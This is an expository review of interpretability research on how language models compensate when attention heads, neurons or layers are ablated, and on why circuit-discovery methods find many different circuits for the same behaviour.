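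Limited evidence suggests that dropout may suppress one kind of compensation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream when nothing is ablated. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, which for two vectors of equal length means the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

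GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models were the two families without this pattern. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link its absence to the models' design, which includes dropout after the attention and MLP parts of each layer. The penalty that dropout adds in simple networks gives this idea some support, because it depends on the sum of the squared contributions, which includes contributions that cancel. If one unit writes 1 and another writes −0.2, the output is 0.8 and the squares add up to 1.04. A single unit that writes 0.8 gives the same output, but its square is only 0.64. Dropout should therefore discourage networks from writing something and then erasing it. But the seven families differ in many ways besides dropout, and the negative name movers show that GPT-2 still has some counterweights.

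### Removing whole layers and many heads

Researchers found that some networks tolerate the loss of a whole layer well before anyone identified a backup head. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted layers from two kinds of image classifier. In the older kind, VGG, each layer's output replaces the previous one, and deleting any layer reduced the classifier to guessing. In a residual network, each block adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer. Deleting any one of its 54 blocks made no noticeable difference, except for the few that shrink the image.

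Veit and colleagues explain this by counting routes. A signal can pass through each block or around it, so 54 blocks offer $2^{54}$ routes from input to output. Deleting a block leaves half of them intact, whereas VGG has only one route. Performance worsened gradually as they deleted more blocks. The error rate rose from about 6% for the full network to about 20% with ten blocks missing, and performance had dropped severely by the time twenty were missing.

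The residual network had never lost a block during training. Veit and colleagues also trained one with stochastic depth, which drops random blocks at each training step, and this made it only slightly more resilient to losing single blocks. This is perhaps the closest published experiment to training language models with whole heads missing, and it suggests that the architecture matters more than dropping blocks during training. It was a weak test, though, because the ordinary network lost so little accuracy from a single deletion that there was little room for improvement. Comparing the two networks with ten or twenty blocks missing would have been more informative.

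Removing attention heads one at a time greatly exaggerates how much of a network is spare. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) individually removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of a translation model. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and half of those improved it. But when the researchers removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with the least important, quality began to fall sharply after about 20% were gone. In BERT, the sharp fall began after about 40%.

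In most layers of the translation model, one head could do the work of all sixteen, but some layers had very little redundancy. In the last of the layers that connect the source sentence to the translation, keeping only the best head lowered the model's translation quality score by 13.6 points, from 36.

Current language models can also work with some layers removed, but how much performance they lose depends heavily on the task and the layer. In *No Free Swap* (2026), Qwen3-8B kept about 81% of its average accuracy on four standard tests after losing 5 of its 36 layers. The same study found that GPT-2 Medium lost 1.6% of its accuracy without layer 5 but 18% without layer 0. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on problems that need thousands of tokens of reasoning. Its score on a general knowledge test declined only gradually as they removed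 layers, but its score on competition mathematics was close to zero after they removed a tenth of them. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked examples did not restore the mathematics score.

Small faults would be expected to do the most harm in long reasoning, as in von Neumann's chain of unprotected gates. If losing a layer adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each token, a one-token answer is hardly affected, but only 37% of 1,000-token solutions and 2% of 4,000-token solutions would escape such an error. In principle, a model can reread its work and correct it, which would act as a restoring stage. The pruned models often did this badly and got stuck in loops, repeating earlier steps or generating doubts about them.

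Errors that build up over a long answer are only part of the explanation. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed single layers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing some layers made almost no difference, while removing others sharply reduced performance in mathematics and coding but left summarisation largely intact. To exclude accumulated errors, Shrestha and colleagues asked for only the first token of the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still impaired performance. The model seems to have no adequate substitute for whatever those layers do in arithmetic, although it can lose some of its deeper layers with little effect.

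A model can also tolerate a missing layer without anything taking its place. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B and recorded how much each later layer's output changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed the later outputs a great deal. Layers in the second half had little influence on one another, although each still mattered for the token being predicted. In this they resemble the fifty small contributors in the earlier example, so some of the tolerance for missing layers is probably not self-repair.

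Gupta and colleagues also switched off half of the attention heads in each Pythia model, sparing the counterweights. When they picked the heads at random, the rest of the network offset almost none of the loss on average, but it offset some when they targeted the heads that retrieve names. Some of the missing heads were potential backups, which may have limited the response. Still, the result for random heads also gives little support for a general defence against random failures, the kind that fault-tolerance theory describes.

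### What a finished model reveals about its training

Ablation can disprove a claim that some kind of training is necessary for compensation, as the Chinchilla experiment did for dropout, but it is much weaker evidence that the training caused the compensation. If a model trained with dropout keeps working after an ablation, dropout may be responsible, but so may the residual architecture, spare capacity or overlap between heads with different functions. The result is evidence for dropout only to the extent that the model would have been less likely to keep working without it.

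Checkpoints saved during training show when a property appears. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent cancellation between layers when the model OLMo 7B was 5% of the way through training, but it had begun to appear by 21%. The architecture was the same throughout, so the model must have learned to do it. In a small translation model, Michel and colleagues found that all heads mattered about equally in the first two passes through the data. Later, up to 40% of them could be removed with a 10–15% loss in quality. Training had concentrated the work in fewer heads, whereas dropout in simple networks favours sharing it equally. These observations don't show what caused either change.

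*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) comes closer to an experiment on training itself. It reports that further training of GPT-2 small on the name task steadily increased the self-repair of one name mover. It suggests two causes, dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit, both of which might add backup heads. Repeating the same fine-tuning with dropout switched off could separate the two. If self-repair grew just as fast, dropout during fine-tuning would not be the reason. This control would take far less compute than training new models from scratch, but it could not show whether dropout had helped to create the original backups, which existed before fine-tuning.

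## What causes compensation after ablation

Without a controlled comparison of models trained with and without dropout, the best evidence about what causes self-repair is the behavior of the components that respond to ablation. If self-repair is fault tolerance, some components in the damaged model should add their own support for the right answer. If it is a by-product, the apparent repair should follow from what those components already do in the intact model. A component can fit both descriptions, so it helps to consider how much each mechanism improves the damaged model's performance.

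### Single heads on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues had studied one kind of sentence, and McGrath and colleagues had removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda wanted to know whether models also repair the loss of a single head on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 logits to the correct next token and ablating it lowers that token's logit by only 0.2, their formula gives

$$\text{self-repair} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

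which means that something later in the model has made up 0.3 of the missing 0.5. The result can also be negative. If the head had been helping and the logit falls by more than 0.5, later components have done worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda treat as breakage.

In "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models", Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's output on unrelated text. They also tested other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama 7B. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so to compare models they averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In every model family, later components made up for part of the loss of many heads, particularly heads in the later layers.

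The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied much more than the averages suggested. When some heads in Pythia-410M were ablated, the correct token's logit sometimes fell by the head's whole contribution and sometimes rose above its original value. One head in layer 20 often had a substantial direct effect, but the size of that effect did not predict how the logit changed after ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism. The variation also fits poorly with the fault-tolerance explanation, since a circuit that corrects errors should return the logit to roughly its original value.

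### Amplifying what remains

Some of the repair happens without another attention head or MLP responding. In Pythia, the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel, so nothing comes after the last layer's heads except the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for these heads.

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length, before the model converts the stream into logits. The output of a head that strongly predicts the right token usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, because other components are predicting the same token. Removing that output shortens the stream, so the scale drops to $S'$ and everything left in the stream contributes more to the logits.

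Let $L$ be the correct token's original logit and $\Delta D$ the change in the head's direct effect, measured at the original scale. If nothing else responds, the new logit is $(S/S')(L + \Delta D)$, so the change is

$$\Delta L = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)L + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

Subtracting $\Delta D$ gives the self-repair that comes from normalisation alone:

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(L + \Delta D)$$

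A small change in scale can matter because it multiplies the whole remaining logit. Suppose the stream has length 100, the head's output has length 5, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.4. Deleting the head shortens the stream to 98.1, so normalisation multiplies what remains by 1.019. If the logit was 10 and the head supplied 0.5 of it, the remaining 9.5 becomes 9.68. The logit falls by 0.32 instead of 0.5, so the formula gives 0.18 of self-repair, more than a third of the head's direct effect.

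When one last-layer head in Pythia-160M was ablated, the scale fell on 91% of the tested tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. Some self-repair therefore depends on which ablation method the researcher chooses.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They regard this as a rough indication. The percentage becomes extreme when the direct effect is small, so they limited it to between 0 and 100% for each token. An average of 30% could mean that normalisation restores 30% every time, or that it restores everything on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest.

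Normalisation contributed a smaller share of the repair when Gupta and colleagues deleted ten of the heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, copy-suppression heads supplied 0.32 and other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. Its contribution never exceeded 0.21 logits as they deleted more heads, and beyond about 140 heads it made the damage slightly worse.

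Normalisation multiplies the logits of all tokens by the same factor, apart from small constant terms, so it can make the ablated model more confident but cannot change which token ranks first. However large this effect is, it is not redundancy, because it cannot recover an answer that the model has lost.

### Opposition that disappears

A second source of apparent repair is components that counteract the predictions of earlier layers. The best-understood example is attention head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, because words that have appeared once in a text often reappear. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. When they removed everything the head does on ordinary text except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect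 on the model's predictions remained.

So the head has a regular function unrelated to failures. It also makes GPT-2's predictions less overconfident, whereas most of the model's other heads make them more so. McDougall and colleagues do not know why training produces such heads. The reason may be that they limit overconfidence, or that they correct crude copying by earlier layers. Dropout is not necessary for copy suppression, since they also found it, in weaker form, in Pythia models trained without dropout.

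On the name task, the copied word is the right answer, so a copy-suppression head opposes the name movers and has less to suppress once they are ablated. McDougall and colleagues found that two such heads produced 39% of the self-repair they measured in later heads.

Rushing and Nanda found the same behaviour in individual MLP neurons, which they call anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, for a net effect of $0.3x$. If the early component is ablated, the later one no longer subtracts $0.7x$. The logit falls by only $0.3x$ although the direct effect was $x$, so the formula gives $0.7x$ of self-repair.

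When a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M was ablated, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and now lowered it less. A few neurons can have a large influence. In Llama 7B, the most responsive of the last layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons responded on different prompts, and in the Pythia test no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out.

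Counterweights raise measured self-repair without improving the damaged network. Without the backup B, the four-component network from the beginning has only A, C and D. Its score is 2.5, and deleting A reduces it to 1. If the network had never contained the counterweight C either, the score would start at 3 and still fall to 1. C reduces the drop from 2 to 1.5 only because it lowers the score before the deletion.

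Gupta and colleagues suggest that copy suppression develops to correct an overshoot in the model's preference for the right name, which would explain why some models have more of this opposition than others. They measured this preference after each layer and found that it rose above its final level and then fell back in the four smaller Pythia models, but was highest at the output in the two largest. Copy-suppression heads subtracted 1.1 logits in the smallest model, about 25% of the final preference, but only 0.2 logits in the largest, about 5%. Smaller models therefore have more suppression that can weaken when the retrieval heads are damaged. Over training, suppression broadly rose and fell with the overshoot, which fits this explanation, though Gupta and colleagues did not manipulate either.

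The cancellation between neighbouring layers found by Patrawala and colleagues may have a similar explanation. They propose that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. In Llama 3.1 8B, corrections were most frequent on tokens whose meaning depends on the surrounding text, such as numbers and punctuation. There were about 12.4 corrections per line break, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Because each correction scales with the previous layer's output, weakening a layer would also weaken the next layer's correction of it.

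### Heads that finish a task

Some heads compensate by promoting an answer, not just by ceasing to oppose it. McDougall and colleagues found that the backup name movers attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and raise its logit when they do attend to it. Ablating the name movers therefore makes the backups attend to the name and copy it. McDougall and colleagues also removed from what the backups read only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the name's logit. Most of the backups hardly changed, so they must be responding to some other signal.

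One possible explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream contains a provisional prediction of the next token and that each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. Several heads at different depths may be able to copy a name. The earliest one to receive the signal that a name is needed copies it and marks the task as complete. If an ablation removes that head, the signal stays in the stream and a later head responds to it. Under this hypothesis, compensation does not require heads held in reserve or failures during training.

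Rushing and Nanda tested part of this by adding heads' outputs back into their own inputs and running the model again. The direct effect of one head in GPT-2 Medium fell further as they added more of its output, as one would expect if that output indicated that the task was complete. The backup name movers provide further support, because they sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, and they also do so on the name task when they receive the residual stream as it was before the name movers acted.

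Copy-suppression heads can compensate for one another in a similar way. Once one head has suppressed a token, the model predicts it less strongly, so the next head suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues found that ablating head 7 in layer 10 often leads a head in layer 11 to take over some of its suppression. This is real backup behaviour, and it follows from a rule both heads always apply.

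There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Some heads responded to their own output by increasing their direct effect, and others showed a mixture of the two responses. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that models do not seem to repair the loss of heads that attend to the previous token, or of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. Gong and colleagues tested induction heads and found signs of repair, so this observation may not hold generally. Some tasks also have to happen in a fixed order. The heads that steer the name movers away from "John" must act before the name movers do, so a head in a layer after the name movers could not take over this job.

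The hypothesis allows for almost any amount of repair, so it would be easier to test if it predicted where repair should be weak. Repair should be strongest for a head that performs a final step, such as copying a name to the output, and weakest for one whose result the next layer needs.

### Accidental failures during training

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, a "natural dropout" that would favour models that can work without it. Rare failures, however, would create very little pressure to develop backups. If a component broke on one training step in 10,000 and its absence raised the loss by 0.1 on that step, a perfect backup would reduce the average loss by only 0.00001. Using the same weights to slightly improve the model's ordinary predictions would probably reduce the loss more.

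A long failure could matter more, but it would work differently from dropout. If a head stopped functioning for thousands of steps, gradient descent would train other components to do its job through ordinary learning. If the head later recovered, the model might have two components able to do the job. In saved checkpoints, the first head's contribution would collapse, another's would grow, and then the first's would return. Natural dropout remains a guess without evidence of such episodes or of frequent short failures.

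Results from Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same text, do not favour the natural dropout explanation. Gupta and colleagues report that the response of other attention heads offset about 80% of the damage left after copy suppression had eased in the smallest model, compared with about 9% in the largest. For natural dropout to explain this difference, accidental failures would have to be much rarer or less harmful in large models. An explanation based on spare capacity has a similar problem, because larger models should have more room for backups.

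### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation compares the intact model with one damaged version. Two measurements cannot show whether a component switched on after the damage or had been responding in proportion all along. Measurements in between can. Reducing A's output in steps in the four-component network would separate B from C:

| Output of A | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
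| Output of B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output of C | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |

B does not change until A is almost zero. C changes by the same amount at every step, including the one where A reaches zero.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* applies this idea to language models. The models judged whether factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. In each of four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The experimenters called these neurons the core and varied them in steps.

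If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, the midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then gives it the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the partner statement. Suppose its activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false partner. Zero ablation is then a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the neuron beyond its value for "false". On the false statement, the same ablation is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal for "false". Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, though not on every pair, and the dose under resample ablation depends on the donor.

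The experimenters then measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict at each dose, by swapping in its activation from the partner statement and recording how far the verdict's lead fell. They proposed that between −1 and 1 the contribution of component $r$ follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ describes how the component depends on the core. If the slope is negative, the component contributes more to the right verdict as the core's signal weakens, and the paper calls the component a counterweight. If the slope is positive, the component passes on the core's signal and is a relay. The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when the core no longer distinguishes true from false.

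Of the 81 later directions tested (mostly single neurons, but also parts of attention heads), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not hold elsewhere in the models, because the experimenters chose directions that strongly promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The four models also performed only one task, with the answer read from a single token.

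A response can have a reliable slope without being a straight line, so the experimenters fitted each line at doses of −1, 0 and 1 and then used it to predict the results at −½ and ½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. Slightly curved fits predicted the results even better, which suggests that the response is smooth and nearly, but not exactly, straight.

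This rules out most components switching on abruptly at one common dose. Components could still switch on abruptly for individual prompts, because the fits average over roughly 480 to 600 pairs of statements. If a component switched on at a different dose for each pair, and those doses were spread evenly, the average would be a perfectly straight line. Plotting the response for single pairs would show whether this happens.

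Partial damage also causes repair. Gupta and colleagues coarsely rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M but left the heads active. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the score fell by only 0.54.

### Counterweights that behave like backups

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* concludes that self-repair is a reduction in opposition that was already there, which describes many of the components it studied. For example, the strongest counterweight in Qwen has a constant of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16, so its fitted contribution is −2.95 logits in the intact model, −1.79 when the core is neutral and −0.63 when the core is fully reversed. It opposes the right verdict throughout this range, but neutralising the core would reduce that opposition by 1.16 logits, which would look like repair.

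But a negative slope can indicate a backup rather than opposition. A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has a constant of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 logits once the core is neutral. The paper classes it as a counterweight, but it is a backup because it matters little until another component is gone, even though it responds gradually.

The constant in the paper's fitted lines is a better guide to redundancy than the slope. At a dose of zero, the core is the same for a true statement and its false partner, so any remaining support for the right verdict must come through another route. The fitted lines show more than a third of the 52 counterweights still supporting the right verdict at zero dose, although most of these contributions are tiny.

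The paper repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small and the name task, varying two of the name movers. It tested ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head described above had the steepest slope, −0.89, which was seven times the next steepest. Two of the other three heads hardly responded to the name movers. The third, another negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the experimenters also controlled the copy-suppression head.

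Five of the seven heads are labelled backup name movers in the paper, and another is a name mover. A name mover that copies less while other name movers are active isn't necessarily working against them. Its negative slope fits the iterative inference hypothesis just as well, in which several heads can do the same job and each does less when the others have done it. For these heads, the dose experiment shows how the response changes with damage but doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

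The paper also reports that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response it audited. This figure and the earlier estimate of 30% measure different things, so they do not necessarily conflict. The 4.5% is a share of the change in the contribution of one strongly responding neuron in each of three models, while the 30% is a share of an ablated head's direct effect and includes the amplification of everything else in the stream. The interventions also differ. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with unrelated activity, which tends to shorten the stream. The dose experiment moved a neuron towards or beyond its value on the partner statement, which does not necessarily shorten it. The paper states that its audit does not carry over to deletions.

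### Learning from damaged text

Models may also acquire backups from imperfect inputs. A head that detects exact repetitions of a name will fail if one occurrence is misspelled, but a second head that relies on grammar might still identify the right person, so training on such text would favor having both. Because the primary head fails on some inputs, this training would teach the backup to work without it, which ordinary dropout almost never does.

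In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how small transformers without MLP layers recover from damaged inputs. They trained the models to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then corrupted some of the numbers. A ten-layer model that had seen only clean sequences still answered correctly half the time when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. After further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, it reached the same accuracy with 90% corrupted, and its accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed.

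The sequences are themselves redundant, so the first result does not require spare components. In a sequence of 100 numbers with a constant step, corrupting 40 at random leaves about 36 neighbouring pairs intact, and each pair is enough to find the step. A model that combines evidence from the whole sequence will tolerate many errors, much as a vote does. Clean training already rewards combining evidence this way.

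Garg and Beck also removed four, six or all eight heads from one layer at a time. Averaged over the layers, accuracy on corrupted inputs stayed close to its level before the removal. Recovery therefore doesn't seem to depend on a particular group of heads in a typical layer, though one layer could matter a great deal without changing the average much.

They describe recovery from corrupted inputs as related to self-repair but distinct from it. The connection would be fairly easy to test by ablating the same heads before and after the training on corrupted sequences and comparing the share of the damage that later components repair. An increase would show that training on corrupted inputs can make a model better at compensating for damaged components. They also found that training on moderately corrupted sequences made the model's response to corruption more nearly linear, which suggests that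 any increase would not come from components switching on abruptly.

### What fault tolerance would require

A component that cancels a fixed fraction of another's output cannot correct errors as von Neumann's restoring stages do. In the four-component network, C cancels a quarter of A's output. If a fault changes that output by 1, C reduces the effect to 0.75, but it also reduces A's correct signal by a quarter, so the fault is as large relative to the signal as before. A restoring stage has to return a slightly wrong signal to its proper level and leave a correct one unchanged, which requires a threshold or some other nonlinear response.

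Backups count as redundant in fault-tolerance theory if they add their own support for the answer, whether they switch on or respond gradually, and even if training produced them for some other purpose. But backups of the kind that iterative inference describes would protect against only some faults. If a name mover copied the wrong name and still marked the task as complete, a later head would have no signal to compensate. Von Neumann's gates fail by giving wrong answers, so his networks have to correct wrong outputs by majority vote as well as replace missing ones.

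One could estimate how much self-repair is redundancy by separating each component's new support for the right answer from its reduced opposition to that answer. If a component's contribution to the right answer rises from −0.2 to +0.3 after an ablation, 0.2 of the change is reduced opposition and 0.3 is new support, which would count as redundancy. The estimate would require an ablation that replaces the missing component's output with one that favours neither answer. If the replacement favoured the wrong answer, a component that opposed it would also be counted as supporting the right one.

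Existing totals do not separate real backup from weakened opposition. The 0.51 logits that Gupta and colleagues attribute to backups in GPT-2 XL cover every attention head and MLP layer except the ablated and copy-suppression heads, so some of that may come from neurons whose opposing effects only weakened. The figure is also a net total, so components that did worse after the ablation may have offset part of the support from real backups.

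## How many different circuits explain the same behaviour

If a network has a spare route to an answer, a search for the circuit behind that answer could find either one. Finding several circuits for one behaviour therefore looks like evidence of redundancy. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) looked for multiple explanations in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. According to a summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Méloux and colleagues trained feed-forward networks on Boolean functions and listed every explanation that met the usual criteria. They found that a single network had several circuits that made no errors, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network's internal states. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network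 size.

Language models are too large for such a list, but researchers who search them more than once also find different circuits. This can happen for three reasons, of which only the first is redundancy. The network may contain duplicate routes that can each produce the answer. The test for a circuit may be so lenient that many unrelated subsets of components pass it. Or the result may depend on arbitrary choices in the search, such as the order in which it examines components, or on the prompts the researcher happened to use.

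### How the test and the search affect the count

The invented four-component network has 15 subsets, not counting the empty one, and an intact score of 2.5. Suppose a researcher zero-ablates everything outside a subset and accepts the subset as a circuit if it passes a test. The number of circuits depends on the test:

| Test | Subsets that pass | Circuits that cannot lose a component and still pass |
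|---|---|---|
| The right answer leads | 14 | {A}, {B}, {D} |
| The score is within 0.5 of 2.5 | 8 | {A}, {B, D} |
| The score is exactly 2.5 | 2 | {A, C, D} |

Three circuits that share no components explain the behaviour by the most lenient test, but only one does by the strictest. B does nothing in the intact network, but it passes the lenient test on its own because the test silences A, and silencing A switches B on.

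The circuit that a search finds also depends on the order in which it tries removing components. Suppose a search removes components one at a time and accepts each removal that keeps the score within 0.5 of 2.5. If it tries A, B, C and D in that order, it ends with {B, D}. If it tries C, B, D and then A, it ends with {A}. These two circuits share no components, even though the network, the prompt and the test are the same.

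### Two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2 small

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits that differ as much as possible. Each circuit is a set of edges, which are connections that carry one component's output to another. The researchers chose edges using DiscoGP, a gradient-descent method that selects for circuits that are accurate, have few edges, and leave the model performing poorly when removed. To find a second circuit, they added a penalty for reusing edges from the first.

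On the name task, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of about 32,500. Each scored the right name above the repeated one on every prompt with all other edges set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1% of the edges that appear in either one. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is small but about twice what chance would predict. Without the penalty, searches from different random starting points gave an overlap of 18.5%. With the penalty, tasks on grammar and on completing code documentation gave overlaps of 5% to 11%.

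The two circuits for the name task overlap more in their components (64%) than in their edges. But each circuit includes about 70% of the components, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%.

Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits differ from backup heads because both circuits are active in the intact model. Their test cannot establish this, because it runs each circuit with everything else set to zero, and that condition would switch on a backup such as B.

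Their own removal test is evidence against calling the two circuits duplicates. When they deleted the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below chance, although about 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. If the second circuit were an independent spare, it would have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the rest of the damaged network interferes with the second one. DiscoGP would also have trouble finding true duplicates separately. If the network held two complete copies, removing only one would do no harm. Because the search rewards circuits whose removal harms performance, it would tend to put both copies into the same circuit.

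Part of the variety comes from a lenient test. Chen and colleagues also used Edge Pruning, another gradient-based method, with two different targets. On the name task, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to favour the right answer, and by 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. On code documentation, the lowest overlap rose from 11% to 34%. The circuits also grew, and larger circuits overlap more by chance, but they grew far too little to explain the rise. Chen and colleagues attribute the greater agreement to edges that preserve parts of the output irrelevant to the task. That may be right, but it also means that much of the disagreement arose because the first target constrained the circuits so little.

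Arbitrary choices in the search explain some of the remaining differences between circuits. ACDC, an older method, works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC examined the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 were common to all of them. A third method, which scores edges by their gradients, returned different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed.

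### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues intersected many circuits, searched what was left, and found a three-edge circuit that gets 86.7% of the name prompts right. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output.

This head is the copy-suppression head described earlier, which lowers the right name's score in the intact model. In the three-edge circuit, it receives no input that could direct its attention. It therefore probably attends evenly to all the words and lowers each name's score in proportion to how often the name occurs. The repeated name occurs twice and the right name once, so the right name ends up with the higher score. If this explanation is correct, the circuit passes the test using a head that lowers the right answer's score in the intact model. In that case, a circuit's high accuracy in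 isolation is poor evidence that the model uses that circuit.

Chen and colleagues use the three edges to argue that no component is indispensable. Deleting any one edge from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while deleting any two reduced it to about 31%. This resembles a majority vote among three copies. But the edges form a chain, so deleting one should disable it as thoroughly as deleting two, and the pattern has no obvious explanation.

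Removing all three edges from the circuits already found cut their average accuracy to 52%. A search that could not use these edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. The search succeeded again once the prompts were split by the order of the names. This result is weaker than it seems, because splitting the prompts makes the task easier. In one group the right answer is always the first name mentioned, and in the other it is always the second, so a circuit could succeed by copying the name in a fixed position.

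### What the non-uniqueness theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also present a theorem to explain why circuits with little overlap exist. Let $J_e(x)$ be the approximate contribution of edge $e$ to the model's scores on prompt $x$, treating the effects of different edges as additive. The theorem assumes that two sets of edges, $E_A$ and $E_B$, have little overlap and satisfy

$$\max_x \Big\lVert \sum_{e \in E_A} J_e(x) - \sum_{e \in E_B} J_e(x) \Big\rVert_\infty \le \delta$$

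In words, the total contributions of the two sets never differ by more than $\delta$ for any score on any prompt. If each circuit's scores also stay within $\delta$ of the full model's, and the model's preferred answer always leads by more than $2\delta$, then both circuits give the same answers as the full model. For example, if the lead is at least 3 logits and no score moves by more than 1, the preferred answer still leads by at least 1.

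The theorem therefore assumes most of what one would want it to prove, namely that two nearly separate sets with matching contributions exist and that each circuit is close to the full model.

A supporting argument is meant to show that matching sets must exist because there are more circuits than distinguishable outcomes. The proof counts one edge for each attention head and MLP layer, which gives 156 edges for GPT-2 small and about $10^{47}$ subsets. If the outcome on each prompt were a single score with ten distinguishable levels, 47 prompts would allow as many outcomes as there are subsets, and a match would no longer be guaranteed. The experiments used a much finer set of edges, so the guarantee would hold for more prompts. Even then, the argument shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and both could be wrong.

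### Different circuits that do the same thing

Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits also compute different things. They used a word-copying task in which the model reads five random words followed by a target word, then ten distractors, then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a mixture that served as a control. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with new words each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

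In every model, circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands, so changing the band mattered little more than repeating the search with new words. Only 21% to 27% of that model's edges appeared in all three runs for a band. Even so, in all five models, a circuit tested on another run's data from the same band did about as well as on its own run's data. The ratio of the two scores was between 0.99 and 1.02.

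Edges that appeared in only one band were no more specialised. In the largest model, adding them to the edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 76 points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Without those common edges, they achieved nothing, and only 1% to 2% of them reappeared in every run. Makou and colleagues also copied the model's internal state at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time.

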